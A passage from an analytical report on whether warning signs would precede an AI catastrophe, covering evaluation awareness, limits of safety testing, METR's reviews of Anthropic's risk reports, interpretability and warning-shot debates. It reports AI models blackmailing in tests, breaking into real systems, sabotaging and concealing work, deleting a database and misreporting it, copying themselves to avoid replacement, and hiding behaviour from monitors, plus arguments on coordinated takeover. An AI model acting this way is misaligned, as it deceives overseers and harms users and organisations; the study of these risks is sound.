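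Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this that measurements are of little use without a theory of which readings are dangerous. AI researchers have plenty of measurements but no such theory. The comparison is a good one, but it also supports a more hopeful reading. Lochridge and other experts predicted the failure years ahead without a complete theory of that hull, and the gauges showed signs of trouble eleven months ahead. Better management could have saved everyone aboard. The case is at least as much an example of a company ignoring its critics as of a warning that nobody could have read. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the submersible's critics could draw on a mature branch of engineering, which critics of AI companies lack.

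### Learning before the critical try

Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he objected that Yudkowsky tends to slide from this claim to the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Researchers can build small models of the failures they fear. They can train a system to deceive, for example, and see whether their methods catch it. This is ordinary research and development, and it usually works. Christiano worried more that nothing forces a company to finish the research before it builds the next system. He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder for science.

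Christiano had answered the argument from apes in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build technology, so when it began to favour related skills in human ancestors, large gains came easily. AI companies have been trying to make their systems useful all along, so they should already have made most of the easy gains. He expected that before anyone built a system that transforms the world, someone would have built a slightly worse one that transforms it slightly less.

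He turned this into a testable prediction that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now, so it would be obvious. But AI could speed up its own development inside a few companies long before it had a comparable effect on the economy, in which case the economic signal might come late or not at all.

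METR's investigation of Anthropic provides some evidence for each side. The acceleration was gradual and researchers could measure it, as Christiano would expect, but it had been under way for about a year before outsiders saw the measurement.

Gradual change can still be fast. In November 2026, Mother Jones quoted Christiano as saying there was a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. He can believe both that people can learn useful lessons about stronger systems from weaker ones and that they have very little time to do so.

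In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether there has to be a first critical try, which he ties to the moment when AI systems first become able to disempower all of humanity if they try. One system might be able to do this alone, or many might be able to do it only by acting together. Carlsmith thinks people can plausibly avoid ever building a single system that powerful, and that they should try to. He is less hopeful about avoiding a group of systems that could do it together while AI agents work throughout the economy.

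How much intelligence an AI system would need to take over depends on what stands in its way, such as computer security, the permissions people have granted it, and other AI systems that might resist. The comparison with brains leaves this out, which is an important gap. People can raise the threshold without knowing where it is, and they can also lower it by accident, for instance by giving software control of their power stations and armies.

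Researchers can also test transfer on a smaller scale by studying one generation of models, predicting how the next will behave, and then checking. AI companies already rely on such reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, cites experience with earlier models as a reason to think that severe hidden misalignment in the current ones is unlikely. It also lists, among its limitations, the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies will change suddenly with scale. A long run of correct predictions would be decent evidence about the next model, but because all of them would concern steps below the threshold, they couldn't rule out that the critical step is different. They would still make it harder to claim that nobody understands anything about how these systems change.

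To learn from a failure, people also have to know what caused it. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu attributes the alarming behaviour of 2026 to companies training their models to score well on narrow measures, such as user approval or the share of tasks completed. He argues that this produces models that cheat, flatter and hide their mistakes. He sees no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better. If he is right, today's failures are a poor guide to later systems, since better training would remove the cause.

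Yudkowsky and Soares are less sure what the failures of today's models mean than their reputation suggests. In controlled experiments, researchers have induced models to try to kill their operators, and the two concede that nobody can tell how far such a model is planning and how far it is acting as it thinks an AI is supposed to. They consider this uncertainty bad news, because engineers will be tempted to dismiss each warning as false. Acemoglu's view would gain support if better training removed bad behaviour in situations that the training never covered.

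### Whether abilities appear suddenly

A developer who could see a dangerous ability coming could stop in time. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that new abilities often could not be foreseen. On some tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, small models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well, so nobody could have predicted the jump by extending the small models' results.

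A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way researchers scored the tasks had produced most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten digits and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a completely correct answer counts, the model's expected score is p¹⁰.

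| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Scores in the first column rise steadily, while those in the second stay near zero and then rise sharply. In a large public collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the seemingly sudden abilities appeared under two scoring methods, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only for the right option in a multiple-choice question. Under measures that gave partial credit, the jumps mostly disappeared.

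This helps people who know which steady quantity to watch, but it is less reassuring about danger, because real tasks, like exact-match tests, often give no credit for partial success. A break-in that takes ten steps fails if any one of them fails. A model's success at such break-ins could go from rare to routine in one or two generations, even if its skill at each step had improved smoothly. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is consistent with everything in the Stanford paper, because k also rises smoothly.

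By 2026 the dispute had moved to METR's measurements of how long a programming task AI can complete, judged by the time a human programmer would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, could complete tasks of about 12 hours, twice the estimate for the previous leader two months earlier. But the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the upper limit of its ability was hard to find. The confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, so the apparent leap could have been real or a statistical accident.

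Mythos, a more powerful Anthropic model, then reached about 16 hours, which alarmed many people. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, pointed out that this figure was based on a 50 per cent success rate, and that requiring 80 per cent gave much lower results. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many different tests, Mythos was close to the existing trend.

METR's data on models that Anthropic had not released later undermined that answer. Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone could support a single step up at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but the unreleased models made that account untenable because they showed continuing acceleration. So the same months could look like a jump, a steady trend or an acceleration, depending on the measure and on which models it included.

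Measurement is also getting worse for the strongest models, where it matters most. On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, even one that a company wrote down in advance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automating AI research. These findings became public in November, nearly four months later.

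### What a passed test shows

A single test run can prove that a model is capable of dangerous behaviour, but testing can't easily prove that it isn't. In 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with real internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

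Even if all 43 runs had gone well, a tester could conclude only that the true rate of bad behaviour was probably below about 7 per cent. If the rate is r, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when r is roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about 3 million clean runs, and they would have to resemble the situations in which the model will be used. No tester can set up a realistic version of the situation people fear most, in which the model could actually take over.

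A search that finds nothing has a similar weakness. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models taking hacking tests and found three cases of models breaking into real systems. The search had missed a set of records that contained a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The second search is much better evidence than the first, mostly because it covered far more records.

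Evidence of danger can also mislead. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and learned from the company's email that an executive who was having an affair planned to replace it. In one version, it tried to blackmail him in 96 of 100 runs. The researchers had designed the situation to leave it few alternatives. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July 2025 the UK institute criticised much of this research for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, and compared it to 1970s studies that credited chimpanzees with sign language. Aengus Lynch, who led the blackmail study, said he had wanted the most shocking demonstration possible so that people would understand the risk. His experiment is good evidence that the behaviour can occur, but almost no evidence of how often it would.

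Good results on safety tests are hard to interpret. In May 2026 Anthropic said it had changed its training and that several later models never attempted blackmail in the original test. It added that the models might have known about the test beforehand. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes* (2026, in Portuguese) reports that other researchers found new problems in simulations. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with a research project without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Twenty runs of a scenario chosen to provoke failure can't rank models by safety, as the researchers warned. But they do show that a perfect result on an old test is weak evidence of how models will behave in a new one.

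If developers penalise a model whenever they catch it misbehaving, it may learn either to behave well or to avoid getting caught. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who hid his drug use so well that he seemed unusually clean. He imagines an engineer showing a sceptical colleague a chart of dangerous incidents falling towards zero as models grow more powerful. The chart would look the same if the models were getting better at hiding their misbehaviour. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says outsiders already face this problem, because they can't easily tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the published alignment tests.

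Anthropic has said much the same about its own results. "A safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it," the company wrote in November 2026, as quoted by Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. (An eval is a test of a model's abilities or behaviour.)

### Models that recognise tests

A model can behave well in a test because it has detected that it is being tested. Researchers call such detection "evaluation awareness", and it became very common in 2026. When the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The institute reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

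In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside its permitted area in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to the news site Help Net Security. But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic said this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall may come from better behaviour and some from better recognition of tests, and the two percentages don't show how much comes from each.

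If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs, its rate of bad behaviour is probably below 0.3 per cent, provided that all the runs count. But if it suspects a test in 960 of them and behaves differently when it does, only the other 40 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect one. The limit then rises to 7.5 per cent, which is 25 times as high.

That is close to the worst case. A model that considers whether it is in a test may not conclude that it is, and may behave the same way regardless. Suspicion could even help for a while, because a model that can't tell tests from real work, and suspects a test everywhere, has a reason to behave well everywhere. As models got better at telling the two apart, this protection would fade and researchers would lose some of their warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that today's models still sometimes mistake a test for reality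 and misbehave where people can see it, and they expect this to end.

Models can also mistake the real world for a simulation. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found, its models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that believes nothing it does is real can cause harm without having harmful goals. The break-ins therefore show that the models can do harm, but they are ambiguous evidence about the models' goals.

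### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies combine test results with other evidence to reach an overall judgement. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through actions of their own at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the known forms of misalignment would probably do little harm, that severe unknown forms were very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably catch much of what remained.

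METR reviewed this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

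The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their effort as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed passages, though it did neither.

Their agreement is reassuring about the models of mid-2026, because a system that can't carry out a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever its goals. But companies are trying to improve their models as fast as they can, and every improvement weakens this reason for reassurance. Good alignment or strong safeguards might carry over to the next model, but a lack of capability won't. METR's favourable verdict is therefore weak evidence about the systems that matter most for the outcome of the transition.

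Showing that a model is weak is also getting harder. According to a blog post on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too near the top for the tests to measure their limits. A model might also underperform on purpose, so Anthropic has to argue separately that its models have no strong hidden abilities.

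METR raised similar doubts in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which warned that some of the company's conclusions might be overconfident. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 edition, found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Cotra thinks the problem extends beyond Anthropic, because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and most companies' claims about it are too vague to verify or disprove. She would like outside investigators to publish as much of their raw evidence as they can so that other scientists can judge it.

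### Looking inside the models

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it works. If they could read a model's goals directly, it would matter much less whether the model recognised a test or was hiding something. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to explain fully how models work, in terms of parts that people could understand.

On 3 December 2026 the team announced that it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and partial answers have become urgent because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written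 reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's.

The partial answers are already useful. Researchers have had some success in translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language, and Anthropic runs monitors that use such tools on its working systems. The tools also help investigators work out what a model was responding to when it misbehaved. But Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. Two leading groups have put aside, at least for now, the project that would have offered the strongest evidence of safety.

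In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, discusses one of the best results so far. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment in 2025, the model behaved very well but often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers found internal activity associated with this suspicion and weakened it, and the model then misbehaved more often. This method directly checks how far good behaviour depends on recognising the test, which the model's answers alone could not have shown. However, researchers can't be sure they have found every trace of the suspicion.

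Like the other methods, this one is better at finding problems than at ruling them out. Researchers can investigate any deceptive reasoning a monitor detects, but if it detects none, they need to know what share of such reasoning it would have caught. They can estimate this by training models to deceive in known ways and counting how many the monitor finds, the kind of experiment Christiano had in mind. The estimate will be too high if deception that arises by itself in a more capable model is harder to detect than the deception they planted.

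## Incidents and indicators that could serve as an alarm

If a monitor caught a model planning to deceive its developers, a few researchers would know first and would then have to convince everyone else. Many people hope that an event, such as an accident that nobody can dismiss, will make that persuasion unnecessary. A good alarm would provide a clear signal and help decision-makers agree quickly on what it means.

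### The fire alarm argument

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that nobody should wait for an event that serves as an alarm. A ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are drills or faults. Yet people leave the building when an alarm rings and often stay when they see smoke. He explained this by common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. When the alarm rings, each person knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody will look foolish for leaving.

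He relied on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while the experimenters let smoke into the room through a vent. Students who were alone noticed the smoke within about 5 seconds, and 75 per cent of them reported it within four minutes. In groups of three, nobody noticed for more than 20 seconds, and only three of the eight groups ever reported the smoke, even though it eventually filled the room. When a student sat with two actors who had been told to ignore the smoke, the student reported it only 10 per cent of the time.

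If three students together had each been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, the chance that at least one would report it would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 per cent. The actual figure was 38 per cent. The usual explanation, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, is that each person hides their own worry, sees that the others look calm, and concludes that nothing is wrong.

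Later research limits how far this result applies. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which found that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies. The presence of other bystanders can even make people more likely to step in. In security-camera footage of public violence from three countries, somebody intervened in about nine out of ten incidents. A fight is easier to recognise as an emergency than a haze of smoke, so the experiment supports Yudkowsky only if the signs of dangerous AI remain ambiguous.

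Inventions have looked distant or impossible to their own inventors only a few years before they worked. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Historians can now pick out the signs that flight and nuclear energy were close, but people at the time didn't know which signs mattered, and those outside the leading project knew even less.

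Sceptics can also discount any achievement in AI by deciding that the task was easier than people had thought. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that AI had advanced and partly that chess was easier for machines than they had expected. Yudkowsky concluded that no sign short of AGI itself would convince everyone, and that people who planned to act "later" would keep putting it off until it was too late.

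He suggested a way for people to check whether uncertainty is what holds them back. People who think there is a 50 per cent chance of AGI within some number of years, but hesitate to support a policy, can imagine that everyone else gave the same estimate and considered the policy a proper response to it. If their hesitation disappears, they were worried about how they would look, and more evidence about AI wouldn't have helped much.

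Nine years later, the essay looks right that the warning signs would be ambiguous, but partly wrong that embarrassment would keep people from voicing fears about AI. Yudkowsky expected the heads of major research groups to go on mocking such fears until nearly the end. But *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) points out that leading scientists now call for binding international limits on AI, and that the heads of the leading companies openly describe their systems as unpredictable. In September 2025, a bipartisan bill in the US Senate listed loss of control among the incidents that the Department of Energy may need to evaluate.

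People can now express the worry without embarrassment, but they haven't agreed on what to do about it. Fire alarms work partly because everyone has practised leaving the building, whereas almost nobody has practised responding to dangerous AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, the American think tank that published the report by Tkeshelashvili and her colleagues, ran two simulated crises that included a loss of control. The simulations revealed a wide gap in how well people understood the consequences.

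### Whether to expect warning shots

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger doubted that AI deception would produce one. In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), he predicted that the first advanced AI systems would be much alike because developers would copy whatever worked, so if one was secretly pursuing its own goals, the others probably would be too.

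A lone deceptive system might act before it was strong enough to succeed, because its makers might replace it or another system might act first. Systems that shared the same goals would have less reason to hurry. They could wait for the best moment and act together, and people would see nothing wrong until it was too late to recover.

In the discussion below the post, Shah objected that people deceive one another all the time without waiting until they can take over the world, and he expected AI systems to do the same. For example, a system might trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money, and everyone would learn from it. He thought that if no warning shots came, the most likely reason would be a sudden jump in ability.

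Kokotajlo replied with the example of a mutiny. Sailors planning one keep quiet until they have the numbers to win, so the captain may get no warning even though their discontent and strength both grow gradually. AI systems might likewise become good at deceiving people, and at judging their own chances, before they became able to take over, in which case their first attempt would succeed. Shah accepted that this could happen with takeovers but didn't think it mattered much, because he expected plenty of lesser incidents beforehand.

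Kokotajlo asked for numbers, and Shah gave these probabilities.

| Kind of warning shot | Example | Shah's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Some damage, mostly to trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its owner would object | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI system in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage and huge news | An AI system blows up an enemy's building and hides the plan from its own users | 60% |
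| A failed attempt to take over the world | A failed attempt to seize several governments at once | 20% |

Each figure is based on the assumptions that abilities grow without a sudden jump, that AI systems capable of that much damage are already doing a significant amount of work, and that nobody has solved the underlying problem in practice.

Part of the dispute was about what counts as a warning shot. Hubinger counted only obvious harm caused by a model in real use, so deception in a laboratory wouldn't qualify. Shah also counted laboratory findings if they could bring experts to agree. Kokotajlo had first thought of incidents that killed someone or cost millions of dollars, because he wanted to know what would alarm people who had ignored the existing evidence. Apart from definitions, Shah and Kokotajlo disagreed about how people would react to lesser incidents. Shah expected governments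 and companies to become much more careful, while Kokotajlo expected only a moderate change.

So far, Shah seems right that lesser incidents would come, and Kokotajlo seems closer to right about their effect. In 2025, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, an AI coding assistant deleted a live database after its operator repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told the operator that nobody could restore the data. This comes close to Hubinger's definition of a warning shot for deception, though it's hard to tell whether the assistant was hiding its mistake or just producing plausible-looking data, as language models tend to do. The break-ins of 2026, including the Australian one, were more serious, but they did not lead the United States and China to agree to slow down.

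The mutiny comparison also has a weakness, because real mutineers sometimes misjudge their strength and fail. Today's models are excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so one might be able to attempt something drastic but unable to tell that it would fail. Companies also replace their models often, which would give a model with its own goals a reason to act before it was ready. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which several models, believing that their developers would replace them, occasionally copied themselves to another server or deleted their successors. These results support Shah's view, but only for models that are still bad at judging their chances, and the mutiny argument gets stronger as models improve.

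### What people would learn from a disaster

In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares answer "maybe." They think a system able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. A disaster that people survive would therefore probably involve a much weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it.

They imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could respond that the real danger is bad people, and that the companies must hurry to build better AI for defence. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they could say that a smarter model would have recognised the trick. Either response would use the disaster as an argument for building more powerful AI.

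Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as their main evidence that large shocks don't reliably make societies more sensible. Before the pandemic, some experts worried about laboratory leaks, especially from research that makes viruses more dangerous. The pandemic killed millions of people, and scientists could not agree on whether a laboratory leak had started it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance of this should have been enough to end the riskiest research. By August 2025, such research was continuing around the world largely without restriction, and the subject had become more political.

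Nobody has established that a lab leak caused the COVID-19 pandemic, so the pandemic is better evidence of how people react to an ambiguous warning than of how they would react to a clear one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI disasters to be ambiguous too, so the comparison still fits their argument, but a disaster with a proven cause might have more effect.

Engineers need to understand a machine to find out why it failed. A fire in 1967 killed all three astronauts aboard Apollo 1 during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA's engineers knew every component of the spacecraft and traced the fire to a probable cause, a damaged wire near a leaky coolant line. Six of the seven missions NASA later sent to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when an AI model misbehaves, its makers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside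 it. The interpretability tools described earlier have begun to change this, but they give developers far less understanding of a model than NASA had of its spacecraft's wiring.

A disaster can also lead to a policy that has little to do with its cause. Terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organised the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the United States went on to overthrow the government of Iraq. Some American officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if enough of them were ready. But people who want faster development can prepare too, and AI companies have more money and better access to the technical facts.

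In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024), the pseudonymous writer Gwern raises the more basic objection that the term is circular. People who say they will take a risk seriously after a warning shot mean that they will believe in it once something convinces them. Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Some people were alarmed, but others saw a bug that Microsoft could easily fix, and Sydney soon became a joke.

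Near misses encourage complacency. The close calls of the Cold War may convince one person that the world was lucky to avoid nuclear war and another that the danger was never very great. Investigators of industrial accidents often find a series of earlier faults that did no harm at the time. Each one made people a little more comfortable with the risk, a process called normalisation of deviance.

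The charge of circularity works against anyone who promises to act after a warning shot without saying what would count as one. It is weaker against Hubinger's definition, because people can check whether a model caused obvious harm, even if they disagree about why. People can avoid the problem by writing down in advance what would change their minds.

In 2026 some people in AI safety made a more practical case for preparing. An ambiguous incident could lead to good rules, bad ones or nothing, so it helps to have evidence, explanations and draft laws ready beforehand. Preparation would also make it harder to invent excuses afterwards. Governments could decide now who would investigate a serious AI incident and how investigators would get the records they needed, much as aviation authorities do for crashes. However, people who count on a warning shot to win their argument have a reason to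 exaggerate weak ones, and after a few false alarms fewer people would listen to them.

### Choosing the signs in advance

In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, who study AI governance, proposed a method for choosing warning signs. They called the signs canaries, after the birds that miners took underground because gas harmed the birds before it harmed people. Experts first list the advances that would have to come before some important development in AI. They then draw a map with arrows showing which advances would make others possible. An advance with many outgoing arrows makes a good canary, because once somebody achieves it, several others could follow quickly.

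Canaries, which are advances that experts expect to lead to others, are better warning signs than impressive results in general, which may lead nowhere. But choosing them depends on experts knowing which advances lead to which. Yudkowsky argued that nobody would understand AGI well enough to list the missing pieces until most of them were in place. Canaries are therefore likely to work better for narrower questions, such as when AI will be able to run a certain kind of fraud, than for the transition as a whole.

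Asking researchers what would change their minds has been disappointing. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom had just agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a score of 80 to 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. A recent result had been between 50 and 60 per cent. Language models reached about 90 per cent in 2019, around the time the two years ran out, and hardly anyone treated it as an alarm.

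Other researchers had published broader criteria. They would believe AGI was close when they could see how to build it with their current tools, when their own work stopped feeling so difficult, or when a system impressed them in conversation. Researchers at the frontier of a field always work on what is still difficult, so their work might not feel easier until very late. ChatGPT met the conversation test for many people in 2022, while others decided that conversation required less intelligence than they had thought. None of the researchers had promised to do anything when their criterion was met, so changing it had no consequences for them.

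Tkeshelashvili and colleagues tried to build a more reliable alarm by adapting a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. Analysts first list what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving troops towards a border. Each item on the list is called an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is called an indication. Choosing the indicators in advance makes the evidence harder to dismiss when it appears.

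For loss of control, the report proposes seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to behave well
- manipulation of vulnerable people, operators or other AI systems
- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
- acquiring resources without permission
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but fails in new situations
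- drift, a gradual loss of good behaviour over time

The report then collects indications and uses them to define six levels.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Several studies agree on the same indicator, or isolated incidents occur in real use |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns appear across different real uses, or two or more indicators appear together |
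| 4, severe | Incidents are widespread, three or more indicators appear in one case, models hide what they are doing, and measurable harm occurs |
| 5, emergency | Control has failed, corrections don't work, and harm is large-scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level. Their evidence rules out levels 0 and 1 because it includes incidents in real use, but beyond that the criteria are hard to apply. The paper links the deleted database to three indicators (deception, self-preservation and scheming), and the case also involved concealment and measurable harm. It therefore meets every criterion in the table for level 4 except that incidents be widespread. But it would be odd to declare a severe risk of losing control of AI because one company temporarily lost a database.

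In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma gives a simpler test. At level 3 people can still reverse the situation, while at level 4 they may be starting to lose that ability. The database incident would fall below level 4 on this test. But a warning about an irreversible change has to come while people can still prevent it, so they would have to decide to act at level 3. The evidence at that level consists of patterns, and people can argue for a long time about whether a few incidents form one.

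The list of indications is also very broad. It includes a study that found security flaws in about 12 per cent of more than 7,700 files of AI-written code, and the report treats these flaws as an example of goal misgeneralisation. But human programmers also write insecure code. If ordinary errors count, the level will rise as more people use AI, even if no one is closer to losing control.

Hiding an army is expensive, which helped Cold War analysts, but a model that recognises a test can hide its behaviour with almost no effort. For this reason, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring after release. They also acknowledge that dangerous abilities may develop in ways nobody has thought to watch for, that companies may already have deployed a system widely by level 4, and that AI may act too quickly for people to intervene.

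The largest gap is the lack of a specified response to each level. The institute plans to publish risk-reduction measures later. Until then, a government could accept that the world had reached level 3 and still have no agreed response. If-then commitments could fill this gap by tying each level to a specific measure and naming who decides when the world has reached that level.

### November 2026

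Outages in November showed how hard it is to recognise an alarm in practice. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reported that the outages drew attention to AI, although the government and the companies said there was no evidence that a cyberattack had caused them or that they were connected.

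The outages resembled a fire alarm in that millions of people could see something was wrong and knew that others could see it too. But only the organisations concerned had the records needed to find the causes, so outsiders had to decide whether to believe their explanations.

The outages were weak evidence even before the organisations explained them. Suppose, for illustration, that someone had thought there was a 1 per cent chance of a hidden AI attack that week, and that such a cluster of outages was five times as likely with an attack as without one. The outages would raise the probability of an attack to about 5 per cent, which would justify an investigation but not the conclusion that AI was responsible.

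AI was indirectly connected, because organisations were hurrying to repair security flaws it had found, and hurried repairs can break systems. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on such repairs, while Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own outage. The public therefore had reason to be concerned about how quickly AI was finding flaws, though this was much less dramatic than an AI attack. People learned something about the strain on computer systems but almost nothing about whether anyone was losing control of AI.

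A week later the situation was almost the opposite. On 24 November, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

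Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to take this seriously, because the people best placed to see a technology coming are those inside the leading projects, as Fermi was shortly before his reactor worked. Some of those people were worried, and others were hearing about it. But readers had no way to check whether "many" meant dozens of employees or thousands, or whether difficulty controlling a model in a test meant repeated rule-breaking, an attempt to escape, or something in between. Sceptics such as Marcus already regarded such warnings as marketing.

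The report led to statements from the companies but no new commitment to stop. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Staff were discussing whether to use future models only inside the companies.

The companies could make the warning easier to judge by letting an outside body survey their staff anonymously and publish the results. Employees would learn how many colleagues shared their fears, which would reduce pluralistic ignorance, and outsiders could track that number over time. The survey would measure opinion rather than danger, so it would need to accompany the test results that had alarmed people.

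Keeping the strongest models internal would protect the public from some kinds of harm, but it would also make public warning shots less likely. A model that nobody outside the company uses can't delete a customer's database, for example. If it misbehaved, employees would be the first to know, and their company would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Outsiders might therefore see fewer incidents just as the models became more dangerous.

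## Bad outcomes that arrive without an event

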